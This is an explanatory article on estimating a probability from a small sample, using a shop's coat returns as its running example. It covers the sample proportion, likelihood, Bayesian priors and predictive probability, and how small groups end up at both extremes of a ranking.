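# Estimating a probability from a small sample: the sample proportion, the rule of succession and shrinkage

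## The sample, the population rate and the next case

Estimating a probability from a small sample means using a few cases to judge how common something is, or how likely it is to happen next. Suppose the first three buyers of a shop's new coat all return it, and the shop wants to know how likely the fourth buyer is to do the same. Dividing returns by buyers gives 100%, which would make a fourth return certain. Three buyers are too few to justify certainty, so the shop needs an estimate that reflects the three returns but leaves some chance that the fourth buyer keeps the coat.

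The problem is common. Most businesses start with a handful of customers, and the blog post *Better Estimation When Perfection Is Unlikely* gives the example of a search engine, which has enormous records but few cases of any one unusual query. The problem also comes up in medicine. The lecture slides in MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) give students a choice between treatments that cured 100%, 95% and 90% of patients. Students then choose again after learning that the counts were 3 out of 3, 19 out of 20, and 90,000 out of 100,000. The treatment with the perfect record is no longer the obvious choice.

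Much of the theory dates from the eighteenth century. As van Elst (2016) recounts in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference*, the English minister Thomas Bayes and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace independently laid the foundations of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with probabilities for the possible answers and revises them as data come in.

### Three quantities to estimate

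The *population rate*, written p, is the share of the whole population that has a given feature. For the coat, it is the share of all buyers, including future ones, who return it. If there is no definite population, as with coin tosses, p is the share of cases with the feature in an indefinitely long run. Statisticians call a case with the feature a *success*, even if the outcome is bad, so a returned coat counts as a success here.

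The next case is a single buyer, the fourth, who will either return the coat or keep it. If the shop knew that the population rate was 30%, it would give this buyer a 30% chance of returning the coat. Because the shop doesn't know the rate, its probability for the fourth buyer has to allow for all the rates that might be the true one.

A range gives the population rates that are still believable after the sample. It is useful because two samples can lead to the same best guess but deserve very different amounts of trust. The online textbook Bayes Rules! gives an example in *Chapter 8 Posterior Inference & Prediction*. Two analysts want to know what share of the artists in major US modern art museums were born in 1965 or later, and they begin with the same rough opinion. One finds 14 such artists in a sample of 100, and the other finds none in a sample of 10. Both analysts' best guess is 16%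 or 17%, but the range is 10% to 24% for the analyst with 100 artists and 6% to 40% for the analyst with 10.

Predicting new cases adds another uncertainty. At a rate of 16%, 20 more artists would include about three who qualify, on average, but the actual number would vary by chance even if the analyst knew the rate exactly. Bayes Rules! accounts for both this variation and the uncertainty about the rate, and gives an 80% chance that the number is between one and six.

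### The binomial model

To estimate any of these quantities, the shop needs a rule that connects a population rate with the samples it tends to produce. The usual choice is the *binomial model*, which goes back to the Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli. It assumes that the rate is fixed, so every buyer has the same probability p of returning the coat. It also assumes that the cases are independent, so for a given p, one buyer's decision does not affect another's.

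*Chapter 2 Bayes' Rule* of Bayes Rules! applies the model to the six-game chess match that Garry Kasparov played against the IBM computer Deep Blue in 1997. This assumes that Kasparov's chance of winning stays the same throughout the match and that no game influences another. Both assumptions could fail if he got tired. Independence could also fail in the coat shop. If the three buyers were friends who shopped and returned their coats together, their returns would be weaker evidence than three separate decisions.

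Under the two assumptions, the probability of exactly x successes among n cases is

$$P(x \mid n, p) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^{x} (1-p)^{n-x}, \qquad \binom{n}{x} = \frac{n!}{x!\,(n-x)!}$$

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that 20% of all buyers return the coat and we want the probability that exactly one of three buyers does. Because the buyers decide independently, the probability that the first returns it and the other two keep it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The one return could also come from the second or third buyer, and each of those sequences has the same probability, so the probability of exactly one return is 3 × 0.128 = 0.384. In the formula, the factor in tall brackets is the number of sequences (here 3), and the rest is the probability of any one of them.

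The same arithmetic gives a probability of 0.512 for no returns, 0.096 for two and 0.008 for three. With the 0.384 for one return, these add up to 1 because one of the four outcomes has to happen.

The order of the results doesn't affect these probabilities, so the shop needs to record only the count. Statisticians call data *exchangeable* when the order doesn't matter in this way. Van Elst notes that independence is a stronger assumption, which researchers usually make anyway because it is convenient.

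The calculations so far start from a known rate and give the probability of each sample. The shop knows its sample but not the rate. It can still use the formula by keeping the sample fixed and varying p. The resulting function of p is the *likelihood*.

### The sample proportion

The simplest estimate of the population rate is the *sample proportion*, x/n, which is the number of successes in the sample divided by the number of cases. For the coat it is 3/3, or 100%. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, on the mathematics site Cut the Knot, calls this estimate "natural (or at least customary)", and there are decent reasons for using it.

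Anybody can compute and explain the sample proportion. It also requires no prior opinion about how often customers return clothes, so two people who disagree about that will still get the same proportion from the same records. This is useful when the people using an estimate don't trust each other's judgement.

The best reason is that the sample proportion approaches the population rate as the sample grows. Under the binomial model, the average of x/n over many repeated samples is exactly p, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is

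$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is 20%, the standard deviation of the sample proportion is about 23 percentage points for samples of 3 buyers, 4 points for samples of 100, and 0.4 points for samples of 10,000. Averages more generally show the same effect. Davidson-Pilon plots the running averages of three simulated random sequences, which jump about while the samples are small and then settle close to the true value of 4.5.

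This is a good argument for using the sample proportion with 10,000 buyers, but a weak one for a shop with only three. Megill and Pavičić (2011), in *Estimating Bernoulli trial probability from a small sample*, object that the standard textbook method for estimating a coin's bias implicitly assumes a large sample and gives wrong results for small ones. The problem is clearest when all three buyers return the coat, because the sample proportion is then 100%, which implies that no buyer will ever keep it.

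### Prior, posterior and predictive probability

To do better, the shop has to consider which rates were possible to begin with and how believable each was. This is easiest to see when the possible rates are few and known. Suppose there are three bags that look the same from outside, with 20% red balls in one, 50% in another and 80% in the last. Somebody picks a bag at random, draws a ball, puts it back, shakes the bag and draws again. Both balls are red. How probable is it that a third draw from the same bag will also be red?

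Suppose 300 people play this game, 100 with each bag. With the 20% bag, the chance of drawing two reds is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 4 of the 100 people will do so. About 25 will with the 50% bag, and about 64 with the 80% bag. The player in the example could be any one of these 93 people.

| Red balls in the bag | Prior | People who draw two reds | Posterior | Of these, expected to draw a third red |
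|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/3 | 4 | 4/93 ≈ 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 25 | 25/93 ≈ 0.27 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 1/3 | 64 | 64/93 ≈ 0.69 | 51.2 |
| All bags | 1 | 93 | 1 | 64.5 |

The *prior* consists of the probabilities of the possible rates before anyone looks at the sample. Here it is one third for each bag, because the player picked at random. The *posterior* consists of the probabilities of the same rates once the sample has been taken into account. Two reds have made the 20% bag very unlikely and the 80% bag the favourite. The general rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem:

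$$\text{posterior} = \frac{\text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}}{\text{total probability of the sample}}$$

For the 80% bag, this is (1/3 × 0.64) / 0.31, or about 0.69. The 0.31 is the probability of drawing two reds without knowing which bag it is, the same proportion as the 93 people out of 300.

The *predictive probability* is the probability that the next case is a success, averaged over the posterior. Each bag contributes its own rate, weighted by how probable that bag now is:

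$$0.2 \times 0.043 + 0.5 \times 0.269 + 0.8 \times 0.688 \approx 0.69$$

The last column of the table gives the same answer, since on average 64.5 of the 93 people will draw a third red. The sample proportion after two reds in two draws is 1.

The posterior probability of the 80% bag (0.688) and the predictive probability of a red ball (0.694) are close only by coincidence, and neither is the rate of any bag on the table. The most probable population rate is 80%, but someone betting on the next ball should use 69%. A cautious person who wanted a range could say that the rate is 50% or 80%, with a probability of about 96%.

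Independence in the binomial model means that if we already knew the rate of red balls, we would learn nothing more about the next draw from earlier ones. Here we don't know the rate, so each draw changes the probability of red on the next. That probability is 0.5 before the first draw, and it rises to 0.62 after one red, 0.69 after two and 0.73 after three. Drawing a red ball has no effect on the bag, but it is evidence that the bag holds many red balls, which would make the next ball more likely to be red. *Predicting a coin toss* (2016) gives the same explanation for a coin, which the tosses leave unchanged while adding to what we know about it.

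Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, run the calculation with a drawer of four coins. Two are fair, one lands heads 60% of the time and one 90% of the time. A coin picked at random has a 62.5% chance of landing heads. If it does, the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 66.8%. The rise is small because a single toss is weak evidence of whether the coin is fair or bent. A shop that wants one number for the next customer can average the population rate over the posterior, since this average always equals the predictive probability of a success, as derived in the course slides from EURECOM.

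The three bags began with equal probabilities, but the method also allows unequal ones. In the chess example, Bayes Rules! uses the same rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for Kasparov's chance of winning a game. It gives them prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, on the view that Kasparov had learned from a first match against Deep Blue in 1996 and would most likely do better in 1997. Kasparov then won only one of the six games. Bayes' theorem changes the probabilities to about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.02, so the rate of 0.2 goes from least to most probable. The predictive probability that Kasparov would win a seventh game is about 0.32, which is higher than the sample proportion of 1/6, or about 0.17, because of the prior.

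How much the prior matters depends on how much data there is. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, consider a drawer with two fair coins, two that land heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. After one head, the 60% type has a posterior probability of 0.39, against 0.29 for the 90% coin, because the drawer holds twice as many 60% coins, even though the 90% coin is more likely to land heads. After a second head, the 90% coin is the most probable, at 0.40 against 0.35 for the 60% type.

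A prior can also rule out some values entirely. No bag has more than 80% red balls, so no run of reds, however long, can push the predictive probability above 0.8. That limit is correct for the bags because the player knows which proportions are possible. The shop doesn't know this for its coat, whose return rate could be any number from 0 to 1, so a prior for the coat has to cover that whole range.

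## How probable the sample is under each possible population rate

Before choosing a prior, the shop can calculate how probable its sample is under each possible return rate p. This probability, as a function of p, is called the likelihood. For three returns from three buyers, it is p³, which is 1 if all buyers return the coat, 0.73 at a return rate of 90%, 0.51 at 80%, and 0.125 at 50%.

The statistician R. A. Fisher gave the term "likelihood" its technical meaning. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he required only that the likelihood be proportional to the probability of the sample.

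### The likelihood curve and its peak

The table gives the likelihood for the coat and for two other samples. In one, two of three buyers at a shop return the coat. The other comes from Megill and Pavičić, who imagine drawing five marbles from an urn with an unknown share of red marbles, putting each one back before the next draw, and getting no red ones.

| Population rate | 3 of 3: p³ | 2 of 3: 3p²(1 − p) | 0 of 5: (1 − p)⁵ |
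|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.590 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.328 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.031 |
| 66.7% | 0.296 | 0.444 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.0003 |
| 90% | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.00001 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two returns from three buyers, the likelihood is zero at a return rate of 0%, which a single return rules out, and at 100%, which a single kept coat rules out. Between those rates, it rises to a peak at two thirds and then falls. When every case turns out the same way, the sample doesn't rule out the matching extreme, 0% or 100%, and the likelihood keeps rising until it reaches that rate. The textbook chapter *Likelihoods* describes the same pattern for ten coin tosses that give ten heads or none.

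In all three columns the peak is at the sample proportion. A little calculus shows that this always happens. The logarithm of the likelihood has its peak at the same rate as the likelihood itself, and its slope is

$$\frac{x}{p} - \frac{n-x}{1-p}$$

The slope is zero when p = x/n. If all n cases are successes, the second term disappears and the slope is positive everywhere, so the peak is at p = 1. The sample proportion is therefore the rate that makes the observed sample most probable, which is a further argument for using it. Statisticians call this rate the *maximum likelihood estimate*.

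However, the best-fitting rate may fit only slightly better than many others, and reporting it alone leaves this out. Megill and Pavičić's sample of five white marbles would occur every time if the urn had no red marbles, but it would also occur 59% of the time if a tenth of the marbles were red, and 33% of the time if a fifth were.

Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of estimating how many tanks an enemy has made. The tanks have serial numbers starting at 0001, and we capture number 2176. A total of exactly 2176 makes this capture most probable, because any larger total would spread the probability over more tanks. Yet it would be remarkable to have captured the last tank made. The shop has the same problem if it takes the peak for three returns as its answer, because that peak is at the highest possible rate.

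In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) accept the mathematics of the maximum likelihood estimate but reject the estimate when all the cases are successes, because it implies that future successes are certain.

### Relative likelihood and the rates still open

To keep the information in the rest of the curve, the shop can compare every rate with the best-fitting one. The *relative likelihood* of a rate is its likelihood divided by the likelihood at the peak:

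$$R(p) = \frac{L(p)}{L(x/n)} = \left(\frac{p}{x/n}\right)^{x} \left(\frac{1-p}{1-x/n}\right)^{n-x}$$

If x = n, the second factor drops out, and if x = 0, the first one does. A rate with a relative likelihood of 1 fits the sample best, and a rate with a relative likelihood of 0.1 makes the sample one tenth as probable as the best-fitting rate does.

Dividing one likelihood by another also cancels any shared constant, which is why Fisher needed to define likelihood only up to a constant factor. Mayo calculates the likelihood for two successes followed by a failure and gets 0.125 at a rate of 50% and 0.032 at 20%. The table gives 0.375 and 0.096 for two successes in three trials because it counts all three possible orders. Either way, the sample is 3.9 times as probable at 50% as at 20%.

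The next step is to choose a cut-off and list the rates above it. The statistician Richard Royall suggested 1/8 of the peak value. Evans (2026) explains in *Theory of Statistical Inference* that if a rate is inside the resulting range, no other rate makes the sample more than eight times as probable, but if it is outside, the rate at the peak does.

For the coat, the peak likelihood is 1, so the relative likelihood is p³, which is at least 1/8 for every rate from 50% to 100%. Three returns from three buyers are therefore compatible with only half of all buyers returning the coat. With two returns from three, the relative likelihood is at least 1/8 for rates from 15% to 98%, which excludes very little. For the urn, the range is 0% to 34%.

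Royall based the choice of 8 on an example with two urns, one holding only white balls and the other half white and half black. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, replacing each one. Each white ball is twice as probable from the all-white urn, so the ratio is 2 after one white ball, 4 after two and 8 after three. Royall thought most people would see three white balls as fairly strong evidence for the all-white urn. Three returned coats give the same ratio between return rates of 100% and 50%. Royall used a ratio of 32, which takes five white balls, for quite strong evidence. With a cut-off of 1/32, three returned coats leave open every rate from about 31% upwards.

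Evans reports the criticism that these cut-offs are arbitrary and that nothing makes the urns a standard for evidence in general. Hacking doubted that such a standard could exist. The same ratio can arise from the serial numbers on tanks and from measurements with random errors, and he saw no reason to think the evidence was equally strong in both cases. A cut-off is still useful if whoever reports the range states it, because a reader who dislikes 1/8 can apply another cut-off to the same curve.

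It also matters that each rate is compared with the peak, because comparing two rates only with each other can hide the fact that both fit badly. Royall discusses a new medical treatment that succeeds for 9 of 17 patients, where researchers want to know whether its success rate is 20%, like the old treatment's, or 80%. The sample is four times as probable at 80% as at 20%. But the curve peaks at 53%, and the relative likelihood is only 0.04 at 80% and 0.01 at 20%.

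### The same proportion in larger samples

If the shop sold more coats and the proportion of returns stayed the same, the curve would become narrower but its peak would not move. The table shows how well a rate of 50% fits samples in which two thirds of the buyers returned the coat.

| Returns | Relative likelihood of a 50% rate | Rates with relative likelihood of at least 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.84 | 15% to 98% |
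| 20 of 30 | 0.18 | 48% to 82% |
| 200 of 300 | 0.00000004 | 61% to 72% |

After three buyers, a rate of 50% fits almost as well as the best-fitting rate. After 30, it is just inside the range. After 300, its relative likelihood is about 4 in 100 million.

The relative likelihoods fall so fast because likelihoods from independent buyers multiply. A sample of 30 with the same proportion is like ten samples of 2 out of 3, so a rate with a relative likelihood of 0.84375 in the sample of 3 has one of 0.84375^10, or about 0.18, in the sample of 30. For 300 buyers, the exponent is 100. Any rate other than the peak has a relative likelihood below 1, so repeated multiplication brings it towards zero.

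The range narrows more slowly than the sample grows. From 3 buyers to 300, its width falls from 83 percentage points to 11, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. When every buyer returns the coat, the range narrows faster, because each additional return multiplies the likelihood of each rate p by p. With 30 returns from 30 buyers, the range includes only rates from 93% upwards, and with 300 from 300 it includes only those above about 99.3%.

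This makes the three medical treatments in the MIT slides easier to compare. The range is 50% to 100% for the treatment that cured 3 of 3 patients, 79% to 99.8% for the one that cured 19 of 20, and 89.8% to 90.2% for the one that cured 90,000 of 100,000. A patient can be confident that the third treatment works about nine times in ten, while either of the others could be better or much worse.

### Why a likelihood is not the probability of a rate

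The curve shows how probable the sample is under each rate, not how probable each rate is. The two are easy to confuse because "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in ordinary speech. Mayo gives the example of a letter promoting a method of choosing stocks, in which every stock listed has gone up. If the method always picks winners, this record was certain, so that explanation has a likelihood of 1. The record still doesn't show that the method is probably infallible, especially since the sender may have left out the losers. Similarly, a return rate of 100% has a likelihood of 1 after three returns, but the shop would be wrong to treat that rate as certain.

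The probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every case must add up to 1, but likelihoods don't have to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* illustrates the difference with two graphs for ten tries. The first shows the probability of each possible number of successes when the rate is 50%, and these probabilities add up to 1. The second shows how the likelihood varies with the rate when the sample has seven successes. For the coat, the area under the likelihood curve p³ between 0 and 1 is 1/4. In general, the area under the likelihood curve for x successes among n cases is 1/(n + 1).

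The shop could divide the curve by its area, so that the total became 1, but it couldn't read the resulting areas as probabilities, because they depend on which quantity it puts on the horizontal axis. On the curve for three returns, 94% of the area lies above a return rate of 50%. Suppose the shop instead describes each coat by the chance that two buyers will both return it, which is p². A return rate of 50% becomes 25% on the new scale. The likelihood of each possibility is unchanged, but 97% of the area now lies above that point, even though relabelling the possibilities can't have made a high return rate more probable.

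A prior removes the ambiguity by assigning a weight to each range of values on the axis. Megill and Pavičić assume that all values of p are equally probable before the sample is taken. Under that assumption, areas under the curve for p, divided by the total area, are probabilities, and the probability that the coat's return rate exceeds 50% is 94%. The assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't come from the sample, and a different prior would give a different figure.

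For the same reason, the range given by the 1/8 cut-off has no probability attached to it. It contains the rates that fit the sample reasonably well, and it differs from the credible and confidence intervals that statisticians usually report.

A statement such as "at least half of all buyers return the coat" also has no likelihood of its own. It covers many rates, and the probability of three returns ranges from 0.125 to 1 across them. To give a single figure, the shop would have to average over the rates, which again requires a prior. Royall accepted this limit and applied likelihoods only to single rates. He would therefore not call the results from the 17 patients strong evidence that the success rate is above 20%, because "above 20%" includes 90%, and 9 successes in 17 are about 22 times as probable at 20% as at 90%. Mayo finds this reading of the claim strange, since a person who says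 that the rate is above 20% has not said that it might as well be 90%.

### Stopping at the likelihood

Some statisticians and philosophers think that a report on the evidence should contain likelihoods and no priors. This position, *likelihoodism*, rests on what Hacking named the *law of likelihood* in 1965. Under this law, a sample is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. In his 1972 review *Likelihood*, Hacking credited A. W. F. Edwards with the first systematic monograph by a scientist in favour of this approach. By then Hacking had given up the law, partly because of the tank example, and Royall became its leading defender.

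Its attraction is that, as with the sample proportion, people with different opinions get the same result. The owner of the coat shop may think that returns are rare and the manager that they are common, but under the binomial model their likelihood curves are identical. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, describes this objectivity as the main strength that supporters claim for the law. Bayesians use the same curve. For two possible rates,

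$$\frac{\text{posterior of A}}{\text{posterior of B}} = \frac{\text{likelihood of A}}{\text{likelihood of B}} \times \frac{\text{prior of A}}{\text{prior of B}}$$

The owner and the manager disagree only about the last fraction.

Royall used a pack of cards to illustrate an uncomfortable result of the law of likelihood. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack and turns over the ace of diamonds. The probability of this card is 1 if the pack consists of 52 aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the pack is normal, so by the law, the card is strong evidence for the trick pack, by a factor of 52. Any other card would have been equally strong evidence for a pack of 52 copies of that card. Royall answered that evidence differs from belief. We still think the pack is normal because trick packs are rare, and one card is not enough evidence to overcome that.

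Mayo thinks this concedes too much, because a method that always finds strong evidence against a normal pack, even when the pack is normal, has no control over its errors. The coats can produce a similar error. If the true return rate is 50%, a quarter of all samples of three buyers will contain three returns or none, and the best-fitting rate will then make the sample 8 times as probable as the true rate does. The likelihoodist can reply that a factor of 8 is only fairly strong evidence and that a larger sample will usually correct the mistake, which is true, but the shop has only three buyers.

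The Bayesian objection is that a shop deciding whether to set aside money for a fourth refund needs the probability of a fourth return, which the likelihood alone does not determine. Suppose, for simplicity, that a coat's return rate can only be 20% or 80%. Three returns are 64 times as probable at 80% as at 20%. If the two rates were equally probable beforehand, the 80% rate now has a probability of 98%, and the chance that the fourth buyer returns the coat is 79%. If only one coat in a hundred has the 80% rate, its probability after three returns is 39%, and the chance of a fourth return is 44%. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

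Royall would have agreed that the shop needs a prior here. He separated the question of what the evidence supports from the questions of what to believe and what to do, and offered the law of likelihood as an answer only to the first. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Tokhadze quotes, recommends using Bayes' theorem when observations can justify the prior, and otherwise reporting only what the evidence supports. Bayes' theorem works well for a disease whose frequency is known, and it would also work for a shop with good records of how often customers returned its earlier coats. A shop without such records could report the likelihood curve but not a probability for the next buyer.

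In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, Gregory Gandenberger considers this a fatal weakness, arguing that there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions without priors. Tokhadze defends a more modest use of likelihoods. Scientists who can't assign a probability to either of two hypotheses may still judge them about equally plausible, and can then use a strong likelihood ratio to tell which is more probable. The shop could use this reasoning to prefer a rate of 80% to one of 20%, but that wouldn't give it a probability for the fourth buyer.

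Martin and colleagues get an estimate without choosing a prior. For each possible rate, they calculate how often it would produce a sample whose relative likelihood is no higher than that of the observed sample. They treat the results as limits on how believable the rates are, then choose the estimate with the smallest expected squared error in the worst case those limits allow. After two successes in two trials, their estimate for the next trial is 0.75. Their method requires the probabilities of samples that did not occur and a decision about how to penalise errors, as well as the likelihood of the observed sample.

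## Why the sample proportion fails when the sample is small

One way to judge a method of estimating is to pretend that we know the true rate and work out which estimates the method would produce. Suppose that 20% of all buyers return the coat, and that 1,000 shops each sell it to three people and calculate the sample proportion. On average, they would get these results:

| Returns among three buyers | Sample proportion | Shops out of 1,000 | Error in percentage points |
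|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 512 | 20 too low |
| 1 | 33.3% | 384 | 13.3 too high |
| 2 | 66.7% | 96 | 46.7 too high |
| 3 | 100% | 8 | 80 too high |

None of the shops gets the right answer, because a sample of three buyers can't give a proportion of 20%. The closest possible estimate is 33%. More than half of the shops estimate that 0% of buyers return the coat, and eight estimate that 100% do.

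### How far the estimate strays

Statisticians call the possible estimates and their probabilities the *sampling distribution* of the sample proportion, and they call its standard deviation the *standard error*. The formula for the standard error follows from the binomial model. If a returned coat counts as 1 and a kept coat as 0, the result for one buyer is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add, so the total for n buyers has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this, or about 0.23 for three buyers at a return rate of 20%.

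A typical error of 23 percentage points is larger than the 20% rate the shops are trying to estimate. The next table shows how this error changes at the same true rate as the sample grows.

| Buyers | Standard error | Chance of no returns at all | Chance that the estimate is within 10 points of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points | 51% | 0% |
| 10 | 13 points | 11% | 77% |
| 30 | 7 points | 0.1% | 89% |
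| 100 | 4 points | almost 0% | 99% |

Because of the square root, a shop needs four times as many buyers to halve its standard error. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, credits this result to the French mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who published it in 1730, and describes a mistake the London Mint made before it was known. From 1150, officials tested the mint's coins by weighing perhaps 100 of them together, and they allowed the total to differ from the standard by 1/400. This assumed that the variation in the total grows in proportion to the number of coins. But the total weight of 100 coins varies only ten times as much as the weight of one, so if 1/400 was a fair allowance for a single coin, it was ten times too large for 100. Someone at the mint could therefore make the coins slightly too heavy, melt down the heaviest, recast them at the proper weight and keep the spare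 gold. According to Wainer, the error lasted almost 600 years.

A shop can't calculate the standard error of its estimate exactly, because the formula depends on the true rate, which the shop doesn't know. The usual substitute is the sample proportion, but after three returns from three buyers this gives a standard error of zero, as if the estimate could not be wrong.

### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

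An estimate of 0% or 100% is a problem even when it is close to the true rate, because as a forecast for the next buyer it leaves no chance of the other result. *When 100% Really Isn't 100%* (Lewis and Sauro, 2006) quotes a 1971 paper by the statistician Chew, who had to estimate the probability that a radar at a US Air Force missile range would work in the next test. It had worked in all of the previous 14, so the sample proportion was 1. The customer was reluctant to accept a figure that people associate with absolute certainty.

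Lewis and Sauro found the same problem in usability testing, in which researchers watch a few people try a task and report the share who complete it. They calculated that if only 90% of all users can complete a task, there is a 59% chance that all five participants in a test will succeed. Most tests of this size would therefore report a completion rate of 100%.

To measure how bad such forecasts are, we need a rule for scoring them. The *logarithmic score* looks at the probability q that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened and charges a penalty of

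$$-\ln q$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who gave 90% to the actual result pays 0.11, one who gave it 50% pays 0.69, and one who gave it 1% pays 4.6. As q approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so a forecaster who declared the actual result impossible pays an infinite penalty.

This may look like an arbitrary way to punish overconfidence, but the score has two properties that make it reasonable. The first concerns honesty. If the true probability of a return is p and the forecaster states q, the average penalty is

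$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest when q = p, so a forecaster can't gain by exaggerating or by hedging. The other property is that the penalties for a series of forecasts add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole series. If one of the forecasts gave zero to something that happened, the whole series had a probability of zero, and no number of good forecasts before or after can make up for it.

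Now let each of the 1,000 shops use its sample proportion as the forecast for a fourth buyer. Of the 512 shops that forecast no chance of a return, about 102 will see one. Of the eight that forecast a certain return, about six will sell a coat that the buyer keeps. Infinite penalties therefore occur about 11% of the time:

$$0.512 \times 0.2 + 0.008 \times 0.8 \approx 0.109$$

A single infinite penalty makes the average infinite, so the sample proportion has an infinite average penalty. A shop that ignored its customers and always forecast 50% would have an average penalty of only 0.69.

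Which forecast is better depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, the penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1. In this example, the sample proportion then has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast of 50%, so the shop would do better to use the sample proportion. The squared penalty is arguably more realistic for a shop setting aside money for refunds, because an unexpected return costs it only the price of a coat.

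A probability of zero is most harmful when other calculations use it. Under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can change a probability of zero given to a rate or an event. Someone who gives an event a probability of zero should also accept a bet against it at any odds.

Larger samples make the problem rarer when the true rate is 20%, as the table showed, but they help less when the event is rare. If 1% of buyers return a product, 37% of samples of 100 buyers contain no returns. So whether a sample is small depends partly on the true rate, and 100 buyers is a small sample when that rate is 1%.

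### Small groups at both ends of a ranking

These errors are easier to mistake for real differences when someone compares many small samples. Suppose a shop sells 100 products to three buyers each, and every product has a true return rate of 20%. On average, about 51 products will have an observed return rate of 0%, 38 will have 33%, 10 will have 67% and one will have 100%. The manager may look for what the products with no returns have in common, or stop ordering the one that every buyer returned, although all the differences are due to chance.

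Suppose the shop has also sold ten products to 300 buyers each, again with a true return rate of 20%. The standard error of each observed rate is 2.3 percentage points, so nearly all of these products will show rates between 15% and 25%. In a ranking of all 110 products, these ten will be in the middle, below the products with one or more returns from three buyers and above those with none. The products near the top and bottom will all have only three buyers.

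Wainer gives a real example from a map of kidney cancer rates in United States counties. The tenth of counties with the lowest rates and the tenth with the highest are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, the South and the West, often right next to each other. Both groups are made up of counties with small populations. In the smallest counties, the age-adjusted rates range from 0 to 20 cases per 100,000 people, while in the largest they are all about 5. Without considering population size, rural life could seem to explain either extreme, through clean air and fresh food where rates are low, or poverty, a fatty diet and a lack of good doctors where they are high.

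The rates spread out because cases come in whole numbers. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, a county of 10,000 people has an average of half a case. With no cases, its observed rate is 0. One case makes it 10 per 100,000, twice the true rate, and two make it 20. The observed rate therefore cannot equal the true rate, just as a correct estimate was impossible for the shops with three buyers.

A similar pattern appeared in schools while American foundations were spending heavily on making them smaller. Supporters had noticed that small schools were unusually common among those with the best results. Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined fifth-grade reading scores (pupils aged about 10) at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Of the 50 smallest schools, six were among the 50 best and nine were among the 50 worst, when chance alone would put only one or two in each group. Overall, fifth-grade scores had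 almost no relation to school size. In the eleventh grade, pupils at larger schools did better on average, possibly because a large school can employ more specialised teachers.

The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation had given about $1.7 billion to education projects by 2001, and it supported small schools intensively. One grant of almost a million dollars helped split a school of 1,800 students near Seattle into five, where students complained of having only one English teacher and one mathematics teacher. In 2005, the foundation announced that it was moving away from converting large schools into small ones. The Pennsylvania figures show that the list of top schools was poor evidence for the advantages of small schools, since a list of the bottom schools would have made a slightly stronger case against them. The figures don't prove that small schools have no advantages.

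People can see this effect in data that provide little evidence for it. Wainer also cites an insurance company's ranking of the 200 largest American cities by how long drivers go between accidents. He notes that none of the ten biggest cities is among the ten safest or the ten least safe. But those two lists include only 20 of the 200 cities, so they would miss all of the ten biggest about a third of the time even if size made no difference.

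Chance may also explain only part of an extreme result. Holsbø and Perduca (2018), in *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, examine reports of violent crime in Norwegian towns in 2016. The highest rate, 1.8%, was in Havsik, which had 1,054 inhabitants, and the lowest, 0.17%, was in Selbu, which had 4,132. Both towns were far smaller than Oslo, which had about 658,000. At the average town's rate of about 0.5%, Havsik would have had about six reports, with a standard deviation of between two and three. It had about 19. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large excess, even in the most extreme of several hundred towns, so Havsik either had a higher underlying rate or had reports that were not independent, such as several from one incident. It is reasonable to believe that Havsik was unusual in 2016 but to doubt that its underlying rate was quite as high as 1.8%.

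One way to check for luck is to look at the same groups again. Holsbø and Perduca compared the Norwegian figures for 2015 and 2016 and found that towns' high rates tended to fall and their low rates tended to rise. Statisticians call this *regression toward the mean*. The product that all three buyers returned would show it too. Its next three buyers would return it at an average rate of 20%, and a manager who had changed the label in the meantime would probably credit the new label for the drop. The solution is to use the other products' records when estimating each product's rate.

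### Whether people allow for sample size

The *law of large numbers* is the theorem that the sample proportion approaches the population rate as the sample grows. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* quotes Jakob Bernoulli's remark that "even the stupidest man knows by some instinct of nature" that its basic idea is true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were less confident in this instinct, and gave the name *law of small numbers* to the mistaken belief that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from.

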